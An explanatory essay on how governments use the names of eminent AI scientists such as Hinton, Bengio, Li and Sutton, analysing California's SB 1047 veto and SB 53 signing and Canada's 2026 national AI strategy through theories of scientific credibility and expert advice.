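# Eminent scientists' endorsements of AI policy: what they do for governments, for public debate and for the scientists

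## What is a scientific endorsement of a policy, and what does a government gain from one?

A scientific endorsement is a public act by which a named scientist supports a policy, a law or an institution, such as signing an open letter or accepting a seat on an official panel. Physicists endorsed and opposed arms policies during the Cold War, and epidemiologists stood beside ministers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have taken public positions on policy in the past few years, as governments have begun to write rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Politicians also bring up famous scientists without asking them. An invocation is the use of a scientist's name or prize to support a policy, whether or not the scientist agrees with it.

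Canada offers a small example. Prime Minister Mark Carney's office announced a national AI strategy on 4 June 2026 in *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). In the strategy itself, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Government of Canada asserts that the country helped invent modern AI and traces the ideas behind today's systems to "the three so-called godfathers of AI". Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto did founding work on neural networks and holds a Nobel Prize in physics. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

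That nickname usually refers to Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. LeCun is a French computer scientist at New York University who led AI research at Meta for years. The Canadian officials, by design or by mistake, replaced him with a researcher who works in Edmonton. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University also comes up often in AI policy. She led the building of ImageNet, the collection of labelled images on which researchers trained the systems that began the current AI boom.

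Hinton, Bengio and Sutton, whom the Canadian text names, are good evidence that Canadian universities produced ideas the whole field now uses. But the paragraph concludes that Canada is "genuinely a global leader" by the measure that matters most for long-term competitiveness, and in the next paragraph the officials concede that only 12 percent of Canadian businesses use AI to produce goods or services. Past discoveries are no evidence on whether the government can raise that figure to 60 percent by 2034, or on whether $50 million is the right sum to add to the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Carney used the same three names in his launch speech, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*. Neither the speech nor the passage includes any of the three scientists' views on the strategy.

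### Four ways to attach a name

A scientist who signs a letter, or joins a list of a bill's supporters, endorses a text that someone else has usually written. All the signatories back the same wording, and a signatory who doubts one clause cannot say so there.

A scientist quoted in an official announcement has more freedom to qualify their support. They can praise a law's aim and say that the law falls short. But press officers often draft these quotations, and even when they don't, they choose which sentences to print.

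A scientist who joins or chairs an advisory body agrees to do some work on terms the government wrote. Joining does not imply approval of the result, but outsiders may well think it does. For instance, the Canadian minister introduced the strategy by citing "insights" from a 28-member expert task force alongside more than 11,000 public submissions. That citation does not show which members liked the outcome. In return for taking part, the scientist gets a chance to change the policy before it exists, which someone who signs a finished text does not have.

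An invocation does not commit the scientist to anything. The Canadian passage appears to be an invocation, since it relies only on biography. A scientist who dislikes being used in this way can object in public, but doing so takes time and may reduce their access to ministers, and people can easily mistake silence for consent.

### Credibility and legitimacy

All four forms work because most people cannot check the science. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied how research reaches decision makers in four settings, including El Niño forecasting and the North Atlantic fisheries. They argue that people who cannot judge a scientific claim themselves judge it "by proxy", based on the process behind it, the organisations involved and who took part. A recognised expert's participation therefore adds credibility.

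Credibility here means how competent and how honest an audience believes a scientist to be, which are separate qualities. To measure it, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, had Americans rate a fictional scientist on nine scales, including expertise, intelligence, honesty and care for society. A Nobel Prize is decent evidence of expertise and intelligence, but almost no evidence of the other qualities.

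A policy is legitimate when people entitled to decide on it did so in an acceptable way. The word has a descriptive sense (people believe that this happened) and a normative one (it really did), a distinction used throughout the entry on political legitimacy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2010). A famous scientist's endorsement might lead people to believe that a policy is legitimate, but it cannot make the policy legitimate, because a Turing Award gives nobody the right to make law.

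Efforts to make scientific advice more credible can make it seem less fair, and the reverse, according to Cash and colleagues. Organisers who want credible findings tend to insulate the scientists from politics and choose participants strictly. This excludes sceptics and the people whom the policy will affect, who then see the process as unfair. If organisers let everyone in, an audience may conclude that politics has tainted the science. The founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put great effort into peer review and vetting experts, but participants from developing countries soon asked why so few of their own scientists were there. Cash and colleagues add that knowledge below some threshold of either credibility or perceived fairness tends to go unused, however well it does on the other. Their evidence is a set of case studies on the environment and farming, and they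 do not claim to know where the thresholds lie. The same problem could arise in AI policy. A translator who fears for her job might accept that Hinton understands neural networks but still object that nobody consulted her.

### Why fame attracts credit, and how far it carries

Eminence is standing that comes from prizes, citations or founding work, and it tends to grow. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton named this process after the verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have receive more. He argued that scientists of great repute get more credit for a contribution than unknown colleagues get for a comparable one. His main evidence was Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. One physicist recalled being irritated, before he was known, when a famous man took the credit for something the physicist had also worked out. He added that he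 was probably now getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton trusted this testimony because it came from the people who gained. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he repeated an admission that Zuckerman should have been his co-author. Her missing credit is an example of the effect.

Merton describes a near-experiment on the effect of a well-known name. The biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby shared the work fully on two papers, published them back to back, and swapped the order of their names. The paper with the better-known Lewontin first drew about 525 citations and the other about 310. One pair of papers proves little, and readers may have cited the one with Lewontin first more often because it reported the results, while the other described the method. Bucchi, in *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect*, recounts a broader finding by Merton and his students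 that a journal accepted papers more often when a laureate was among the authors, though laureates may also write better papers.

Merton thought scientific fame had a use. Any one chemist read about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals, so a known name helped readers choose. Government announcements compete for attention in much the same way, and attention is probably the surest thing a government gains from an eminent scientist. Newspapers will print Hinton's view of a bill and ignore the same view from a little-known lecturer. But eminent scientists are a skewed sample. Merton used the phrase "the 41st chair" for people who deserved a seat in the French Academy but never got one of its forty, such as Descartes and Molière. The Nobel committees likewise passed over Mendeleev. A minister can quote a laureate in support of a bill, but scientists of equal merit without the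 prize may think it a bad one.

A prize is also evidence of expertise in only one field. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls people who pass confident judgement outside their own field trespassers. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons, and then declared that huge doses of vitamin C could treat colds and cancer. Researchers tested the idea and found no such benefit. Pauling accused them of fraud, while vitamin manufacturers paid for his campaign to promote vitamin C.

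Few AI endorsements are as simple as that. Most policy questions are what Ballantyne calls hybridized, meaning that answering them takes evidence or skills from several fields. A legislature deciding whether companies must test frontier models before release, for example, needs computer scientists to assess what the models can do and whether the tests would catch it, economists to estimate the cost to small firms, and lawyers to judge whether a regulator could enforce the rule. No field can settle how much risk a society should accept. Hinton's opinion is strong evidence on the computer science and weak evidence on the rest, but a press release that cites him seldom separates the two.

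Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects to Ballantyne by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The objection has some force here, because AI policy is a young field and no group has a long-established claim to expertise in it. Even so, anyone who wants to defer to Turing Award winners must first choose among them, and the award doesn't help with that choice. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could endanger humanity, while LeCun, who shared the award with them for related work, has dismissed the fear.

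### What officials do with experts

In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, Christina Boswell (2008) distinguishes three ways officials use experts. The examples below are invented, but the conditions are hers.

- Instrumental use is using expert knowledge to decide what to do. A health ministry asks epidemiologists which age group to vaccinate first, and orders doses to match. Boswell expects this from organisations that stand or fall by their results, when they recognise a gap in what they know.
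- Legitimizing use is using experts to show that an organisation is fit to decide. A new AI office hires a celebrated professor to head a research unit and mentions the unit in every speech. Boswell expects this from organisations that live by their statements and decisions, when the people around them set store by expertise.
- Substantiating use is using experts to support a position already held. A minister who has settled on a bill quotes the laureate who likes it. Boswell expects this where a policy is contested and the contestants accept that evidence should settle the matter. Where they are fighting over values or interests, popular support counts for more and the laureate for less.

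An organisation that is unsure of its budget, remit or survival is more likely to turn to experts for any of these reasons.

Boswell applied the scheme to the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002, officially to supply research for better immigration policy. Few of the Commission's migration staff knew its studies, apart from the handful of officials who ran it. One study, on the reception of asylum seekers, came out when the relevant directive was already in force. The Commission mailed glossy reports to members of the European Parliament with letters from the director general. Senior officials also thought that research on sensitive subjects, such as migrants in the health sector, could get reluctant governments used to discussing them. Boswell drew on nine interviews, ten questionnaires, three meetings and official documents. She chose a case where she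 already expected symbolic uses, so it illustrates them but doesn't show how common they are.

*The symbolic functions of knowledge* (Boswell 2009) uses "symbolic" to cover both the legitimizing and substantiating uses, in which officials value knowledge as a signal of authority and not for its content. They need not be cynical, since the habit can be so ingrained that they don't think about it. A civil servant who mentions three "godfathers of AI" in a draft may think only that such documents begin this way. The Canadian passage is closest to the legitimizing use, because it displays expertise without drawing on any expert's opinion.

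In a later essay, *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms*, Boswell (2014) argues that governments are keenest to publicise research when its value is symbolic, and tend to keep quiet about research that changed what they did. Endorsements are public by definition, so a collection of them will overstate how often governments use scientists symbolically. An adviser who talked a minister out of a bad clause may leave no trace. Since every endorsement is public, publicity cannot show which ones were symbolic. A better test is whether the policy changed after the scientist gave an opinion. Boswell adds that her findings, which come from immigration policy, may not hold as widely in more technical areas. AI is technical, but it is also contested, and ministries are still dividing up responsibility for it. She expects symbolic use under those last two conditions.

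### What the scientist is doing

*Making sense of science in policy and politics*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke, describes four idealized roles that scientists can choose. The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy, though such a person may not exist. The science arbiter answers a decision maker's factual questions. The issue advocate argues for one option, or at least for narrowing the options. The honest broker sets out the range of options and sometimes widens it, much as a travel website lists the flights and leaves the choice to the traveller.

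The last two rest on rival views of democracy, as a reviewer in American Scientist explains. One, which Pielke names after James Madison, is that scientists compete like any other interest group. The other, which he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, is that experts owe the public a clear set of choices.

In *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) calls open advocacy a noble role in any democracy, but warns that it lends the authority of science to a cause and that debate suffers when science merely lines up with existing political camps. He mainly criticizes the stealth issue advocate, who argues for one option while claiming only to report the science.

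Signing a letter in support of a bill is issue advocacy, usually done openly. Chairing a panel can be arbitration or brokering, but Pielke thinks one person can hardly do either in a heated dispute, since everyone has biases and nobody knows everything that matters. He would give both jobs to committees. Others doubt that even a committee can be neutral. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), takes its alternative from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. He argued that all analysis serves some values over others, so experts should admit their side and still help people solve the problem together. That seems right about individuals, and Pielke partly concedes it, but it is a weaker objection to a committee whose members have declared different sides.

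When a politician invokes a scientist, the scientist plays none of these roles, because the politician is the one speaking. Pielke's definition of the stealth advocate also covers politicians, and a minister who responds to a question about a bill's cost by mentioning a Nobel Prize fits it rather well.

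## How did California use named scientists to reject one AI law and adopt another?

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on frontier AI on 29 September 2024 and signed another on 29 September 2025. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both bills, and Newsom's office published quotations from the same three experts both times. This makes the two decisions unusually comparable, though not perfectly so, because AI models improved a good deal during that year and some companies became more open to regulation.

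### What SB 1047 would have required

The 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises SB 1047's main duties. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks, add reasonable safeguards and let outside auditors check the work. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and set up a state board to oversee the scheme.

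Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Fines could have reached 10 percent of a model's computing costs for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model with $100 million in computing costs.

### Scientists on both sides

Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, along with more than 70 other academic researchers. Li, LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed it. Ng is a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team and the online course company Coursera. In July 2024 he told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but the bill was not one of them. He and LeCun, whose employer Meta also opposed the bill, have argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI, not the development of models.

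The fullest argument between eminent scientists took place in the opinion pages of *Fortune* in August. Li (2024) argued that the bill would harm the American AI ecosystem. She objected that it would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused a model, although no developer can predict every use. She feared that a mandatory "kill switch" would deter programmers from building on openly released models, since those models might vanish, and would also harm universities, which depend on them for teaching and research. She thought the $100 million threshold was arbitrary and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She said she was not against regulating AI and offered to help Wiener write something better.

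Nine days later, Bengio (2024) replied in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He called the bill a bare minimum because developers would assess their own risks, only the very largest models would be covered, and most of the duties matched promises that companies had already made at the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He did not want companies to keep judging their own work. He pointed out that the kill switch requirement covered only models still under the developer's control, an exception that Wiener had written for open-source developers. Like Li, he would have preferred a federal law, but he thought Congress was too gridlocked to pass one.

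Bengio seems to be right about the kill switch. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, also mentions amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", which plainly excludes a copy on a stranger's computer. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus disputed Li's point on liability. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, he told her that the bill concerned a short list of disasters, such as mass casualties and large cyberattacks, and required reasonable safeguards against them, not a forecast of every use. That weakens her objection but doesn't dispose of it, because a company's lawyers might still worry about what a court would find reasonable. Li conceded that academic models then fell below the threshold, so her worry about universities was about the future.

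These disputes are about how to read a statute and how programmers and lawyers would react to it, so the question is hybridized in Ballantyne's sense. Li and Bengio both gave reasons a reader could check.

The people who cited the scientists were less careful. On 9 August the state's Chamber of Commerce told its members that the "Godmother of AI" had warned against the bill (CalChamber, 2024). Eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it well-intentioned but ill informed. Fortune (2024) reported that they sided with Li. Pelosi described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic", according to the journalist Garrison Lovely in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. Bengio's side was organised too, and according to a note under his article, Wiener's office had helped to arrange it.

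### The veto and the three quotations

Governor Newsom was openly undecided about Wiener's bill. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*) that his decision might depend on "who the last person on the call was". Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted a veto. Elon Musk and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry wanted him to sign, and nearly 80 percent of voters in a national YouGov poll backed the bill. Hinton also supported it. He already had a Turing Award, but his Nobel Prize came nine days after the veto. Newsom rejected the bill although the endorsements, taken together, favored it.

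Newsom (2024) explained his veto to the state senate in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, which names no scientists. He argued that the bill might give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised models could be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used for high-risk purposes. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence on where AI capabilities are heading.

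*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), a news release from the California Governor's Office, opens with the news that Fei-Fei Li, the "godmother of AI," would help lead the state's work on AI guardrails. The governor's veto of SB 1047 appears only in the next paragraph. Li's partners were Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino "Tino" Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The release first identifies Cuéllar, a lawyer, by his most scientific credential, a seat on a National Academy of Sciences committee. He is also president of the Carnegie Endowment, whose staff had set out both sides of the SB 1047 debate that month.

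None of the three experts mentioned SB 1047 in their printed quotations. Cuéllar wrote of enormous benefits and real risks, and of getting the balance right. Chayes wanted to nurture the innovation economy while protecting people from bad actors and grave harms. Li wrote that governing AI well depends on scientific evidence. Hinton or Bengio could readily have signed all of these statements. The three experts endorsed the new advisory effort but not the veto. Two of their universities had already worked with the state under a 2023 executive order.

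Newsom's release put the veto, a promise of science and three distinguished names on one page, so a hurried reader would probably have concluded that all three experts thought the bill unscientific. That was roughly true of Li, but the quotations from Cuéllar and Chayes don't show whether they agreed. Every word of the release was accurate, so none of the three could easily have complained about the impression it gave.

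The press mostly repeated the nickname. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* used it, and so did Brice (2024) in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, which described a task force led by Li. Google, which had opposed the bill, said it looked forward to working with the governor's initiative.

### Li's company

Brice also reported that Li had founded World Labs, a startup that had raised $230 million. The governor's office left this out of its release and identified her only as co-director of a Stanford institute. Her biographical note in Fortune in August had not mentioned the company either.

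Lovely thought this a serious omission. He pointed out that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who relied on Li had disclosed that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had backed the company. He also called her claim about the kill switch false. Those who welcomed the veto did not address the matter. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", rather than big tech, to dominate. Her argument was close to Li's own case for universities and small firms.

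World Labs and its investors could have lost money if the bill had made larger companies slower to release models that startups build on. The bill would probably not have bound World Labs directly, because a company that had raised $230 million in total was unlikely to spend $100 million training one model any time soon. Li's pleas for university computing would not obviously have made her richer either. Nothing public shows that her interest in World Labs shaped her opinion, but readers can't judge an interest they don't know about. Many advisory panels require a declaration of interests, and Li could have made one in a sentence.

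### What the working group did

The advisers became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. The three co-leads wrote it with about twenty other scholars, nearly all from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment. The 24 reviewers thanked in the report include Bengio, the most prominent academic critic of Newsom's veto, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many warnings about AI.

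Bommasani and colleagues relied mainly on comparisons between AI and earlier technologies. They used the tobacco industry to show what happens when companies suppress research on their own products. They argued for independent checks by pointing out that oil companies had known about climate change from internal studies. The early internet was their example of how hard it is to add security once engineers have settled the basic design. They also cited regulation that they thought had worked, such as building codes and seat belt requirements.

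The governor had asked for a science-based analysis of the trajectory of frontier models, but the group did little original work on that. For the state of the technology it relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, and repeated that report's finding that experts disagree about whether capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. Between the draft and the final version of its own report, the group added recent findings on risk, including a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.

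More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the submissions. Some commenters objected to the draft's comparison of AI companies with tobacco companies, saying that AI companies were far more open about safety. The group kept the comparison, with a disclaimer about the companies' motives. Commenters split on whether regulators should define a frontier model by computing power, and the group hardened its criticism of using computing power alone. It summarised the objections and acknowledged that it still disagreed with many of them, but did not say who had made them. The consultation was better than most expert panels manage, but an outsider cannot tell whose objections prevailed.

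The authors took no position on any bill. They offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and left the drafting to legislators. This kept them out of a fight between Newsom and Wiener, and it fits Pielke's roles of science arbiter or honest broker better than his issue advocate. It also let Newsom accept the report without admitting that his veto had been a mistake, and let Wiener use it too.

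Newsom released the group's report with the California Governor's Office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), in which he attacked a federal proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. Besides having the group's endorsement, he was now invoking its work in a campaign against the president. The group had written about how state and federal rules might fit together, but it had not written the report for that purpose.

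### What reached SB 53

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, began as a smaller measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He and his colleagues expanded it after the final report. The table compares the group's main recommendations with the law that Newsom signed.

| The working group's advice | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Companies should publish their safety and security practices and their tests before release | Mostly adopted. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model |
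| Companies should disclose more about training data and about how people use their models | Not adopted. An earlier state law covers training data |
| Independent outsiders should verify companies' claims | No duty. Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Independent researchers who test models need legal protection (a "safe harbor") | Not adopted |
| Whistleblower protection should perhaps extend to dangers that break no law | Adopted, but only for employees whose job concerns safety risks |
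| Developers must report serious incidents, and users may do so | Adopted. Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Thresholds should not rest on computing power alone or on generic measures of company size, and should be easy to change | Mostly ignored. 10²⁶ operations triggers the basic duties and revenue triggers the rest. Only the Legislature can change them |

The bill followed the advice more closely in July than in September. The Assembly committee's July amendments included annual third-party audits from 2030, which its staff presented as a way to carry out the group's recommendations. By 11 September legislators had removed the audits. According to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they made this and other changes "to address opposition concerns". They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million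 to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, ended the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer, and allowed companies to keep assessments of models used internally out of public view.

When Newsom signed SB 53, the three experts issued a joint statement, this time endorsing a named law. It appeared in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) and said that the law "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" in their report. "Towards" was fair, but the experts did not tell readers that legislators had cut mandatory verification. Two months later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticized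 the lack of mandatory verification, quoting the experts' own warning that transparency alone is not enough. The advocacy group feared that without outside verification the state could enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

Before the signing, Senator Scott Wiener's office also invoked the experts, announcing in a release titled *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the group. Further down, the office acknowledged that the group's members had endorsed no specific legislation. It also quoted new endorsers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who remarked that AI companies face fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

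### Did the experts change the policy?

The dates are the best evidence that the scientists' report influenced SB 53. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, three weeks before the final report. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53*, lists the duty to publish safety frameworks among the Assembly's later amendments. The committee also added several provisions that explicitly cited the report, and Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group and helping to refine the bill. Newsom had vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk a year before he signed SB 53, and in between, a panel he had chosen told him that the evidence for such risks was growing. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* credited the group with helping to lay the groundwork for the law.

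On the other reading, Newsom had already decided what he could accept, and the experts supported it. He appointed the group on the day of the veto and chose a public opponent of the bill as one of its leaders. Much of what the group recommended was already in SB 1047, including safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. SB 53 dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the audits and the large fines, which companies had most reason to dislike. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Meta called it a positive step, although the Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups still opposed it.

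The threshold is the strongest evidence against the view that expert advice drove the outcome. Newsom had rejected SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. His expert panel agreed that size alone was a poor trigger, as TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* noted. He then signed SB 53, which covers only models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Like SB 1047, it leaves out small developers of dangerous specialised models. Either Newsom changed his mind about his main objection, against his own panel's advice, or it had never been his main objection. He did not explain this in his signing announcement.

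The second reading fits the veto better. The experts had not yet done any work that day, so their names could only support a decision already taken or show that the governor's office was fit to take the next one (Boswell's substantiating and legitimizing uses). The signing is a more mixed case. The group probably supplied some of the law's content, and it made disclosure rules easier for a wary governor to sign. But its advice on audits and on who should update the definitions met organised opposition, and legislators, not Newsom, cut those provisions, perhaps because they feared a second veto. A clearer verdict would require knowing what the governor's staff, Wiener and the companies said in their private negotiations in August and September 2025.

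## How does Canada use the names of Hinton and Bengio?

The Canadian government promotes scientists who are more likely to embarrass it than the experts Governor Newsom's office quoted. Of the three "godfathers of AI" it boasts about, Hinton and Bengio warn in public that the technology could slip out of human control, and both want stricter rules than Canada has. The country had no general law on AI when its new strategy came out in June 2026. Its main attempt at one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when the government prorogued Parliament in January 2025, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies*.

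### Godfathers and doubters on the same page

The Government of Canada names Hinton, Bengio and Sutton twice in its strategy, *AI for All*, once in the passage on research leadership and once at the start of the chapter on infrastructure. In that chapter, officials write that "Canada is where modern AI began" and credit the three men with groundbreaking work there. They add that research alone will not secure the country's future, then set out plans for a public supercomputer, large Canadian data centres and more funded research posts. The names therefore introduce a case for spending on computers, again without the men's own views on it.

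The strategy does not mention that Hinton and Bengio are afraid of what they helped to build. Officials never refer to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, and they only hint that people might lose control of such systems, in a box about Bengio's laboratory. The page that praises the godfathers of AI also lists the country's weaknesses, including low trust in AI. As one sign of this low trust, officials cite a finding that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, without mentioning that two of the godfathers, Hinton and Bengio, agree.

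The strategy covers deepfakes, fraud, election interference and the safety of children. Hinton and Bengio worry about these too, and a government can reasonably focus on harms that are already happening. But officials who present the two men as the country's great authorities on AI should explain, at least in a sentence, why the strategy doesn't address their main concern.

### What the two men asked for

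Hinton and Bengio both testified to a Senate committee a few months before the strategy came out. On 26 February 2026 the chair, Rosemary Moodie, welcomed Hinton as the "Godfather of AI", according to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). Hinton wanted companies to test chatbots thoroughly before release and disclose the tests and results. He said it should be a crime to release a chatbot without extensive checks on whether it might encourage suicide. He also wanted far more research on how to stay in control of machines smarter than people, which he guessed 1 percent of AI researchers or fewer work on. He still did not understand why Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which he thought was rather mild.

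Hinton told the senators that he was "a complete amateur at policy", and he declined to answer questions about protecting Canadian data from the American government and keeping unregulated chatbots out of the country. Senator Flordeliz Osler assured him that nobody at the table would call him an amateur at anything. She was being polite, but her remark shows how an audience can credit a scientist with expertise he has just disclaimed. Hinton also went beyond his field when he forecast mass unemployment and a vanishing tax base, which are questions for economists, though he admitted that his 2016 prediction about radiologists had failed.

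Bengio was more specific when he appeared on 12 March, according to the Senate of Canada. His top priority was transparency, with companies having a duty to assess their risks and report them to the government and, where possible, to the public. His second was a regulator with the power to stop a company when the risk passes a threshold. He recommended California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as models for Canada, and mentioned that he had led one of the working groups on the European code.

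The table sets their requests beside the government's promises.

| What they asked for | What the government promised in June |
|---|---|
| Companies must test models before release and report the results (both) | No general duty. An online safety law should make chatbots safer, a certification scheme will help people find trustworthy products, and the AI Safety Institute will evaluate some models itself |
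| A regulator can stop a company when the risk is too high (Bengio) | Nothing |
| The law should make clear who pays when AI causes harm (Bengio) | Only a promise to hold people accountable for online harms |
| Much more research on keeping AI safe and under control (both) | $50 million for the AI Safety Institute, and support for models "built with safety at their core" |
| Middle-sized countries should act together (both) and work towards treaties (Bengio) | An alliance with Germany and others on technology, procurement and shared safety standards. No treaty |
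| Developers must test "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and alter, before releasing them (Bengio) | Support for open-source AI, with no such test |
| A plan for mass unemployment, perhaps including a tax on AI agents (Hinton) | A forecast of up to 250,000 new jobs, statistics on AI's effects on work, and tax breaks for companies that invest |

The government was willing to pay for safety research, but it left out nearly everything that would force a company to show that a model is safe. Bengio had supplied some arguments that officials could have used to justify this caution. He told the senators that American companies could withdraw their products if Canada alone passed strong laws, and that the civil service clearly lacked the expertise to enforce such laws. He saw these as reasons to recruit a dozen or so like-minded countries and to start hiring, since graduates would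 train for the work if governments offered jobs.

Ministers and Bengio agree most about sovereignty. He warned the senators that half the economy might run on AI within a few years, and compared depending on American and Chinese models to buying all one's oil from two countries. He urged the government to use its purchasing power to help Canadian companies and to build models with allies. The strategy includes all of this. His influence on it is hard to judge from outside, because he was also advising the government in private and the alliance with Germany predates his testimony by a month. Hinton said that he "wasn't really consulted" on the strategy. He had been invited but was too busy to accept, which he called his own fault.

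### An argument about consensus

Members of the House of Commons had already quarrelled over the two men's names. Early in 2026 the ethics committee questioned Evan Solomon, the minister for AI (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois member, pointed out that Nobel laureates and the heads of leading AI companies were warning of a danger to humanity, and asked what Solomon would do about superintelligence.

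Solomon answered by citing the godfathers of AI. He said Hinton had won the Nobel Prize and was concerned, and Bengio had won the Turing Award and was part of the country's safety work. Sutton, however, had "a slightly different view", which the minister did not describe, and so there was "not necessarily a lot of consensus". Thériault replied that more than 350 people, including Hinton and Bengio, had signed a letter about the risk, "so don't tell me there is no consensus". He allowed that experts might disagree about how much time was left, but compared them to people playing Russian roulette and arguing over whether the gun held one, two or three bullets.

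He then asked whether the minister would recommend a pause in development, as Hinton and Bengio did. Solomon replied that the government had put $50 million into the AI Safety Institute, "working with Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award". This tells the committee nothing about a pause, and the prize does nothing to fill the gap. But Thériault's question was loose as well. Bengio did sign a 2023 call for a pause in training the most powerful systems, whereas Hinton told the senators that he did not believe in slowing AI down, because it has too many good uses. (He has also backed a ban on developing superintelligence, which is a narrower demand.)

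Later in the meeting, after the minister's part of the hearing, a civil servant cited Bengio's work against Bengio's own views. Thériault had asked Mark Schaan, an associate deputy minister with a doctorate in social policy, for his position on an earlier witness's proposal that Canada ban superintelligence at home and lay the groundwork for an international treaty. Schaan listed the government's safety bodies and its good relations with Bengio. He then said, according to openparliament.ca, that Bengio's own "report for the UN" had found "no consensus on the future of AI" and had left the matter to governments and societies.

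Schaan named the wrong sponsor. He evidently meant the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned and about 30 countries back, along with the UN and other organisations. Bengio had separately just become co-chair of a UN scientific panel, which may explain the slip. Schaan was right that the report's contributors disagree about how fast AI will advance. But experts can disagree about when a danger will arrive and still agree that it exists, which was Thériault's point. Thériault's own evidence was also weak, because a letter shows only that its signatories agree with one another, and people who disagree don't sign.

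Bengio does have a view on the question Thériault asked. He told the senators that international coordination was the only stable long-term option and that countries like Canada should not wait for the United States and China to begin. He also said that governments may have to set their barriers higher than they would need with full knowledge, because evidence on AI's harms takes months or years to gather while the technology keeps moving. An official can reject that reasoning, but quoting Bengio's uncertainty without it gives a misleading idea of his position. Schaan, however, offered the lack of consensus as a reason for the strategy's chapter on protecting Canadians, not as a reason to do nothing.

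The exchange also shows that ministers can choose which of the three godfathers of AI to cite, mentioning Hinton to sound worried or Sutton to sound relaxed.

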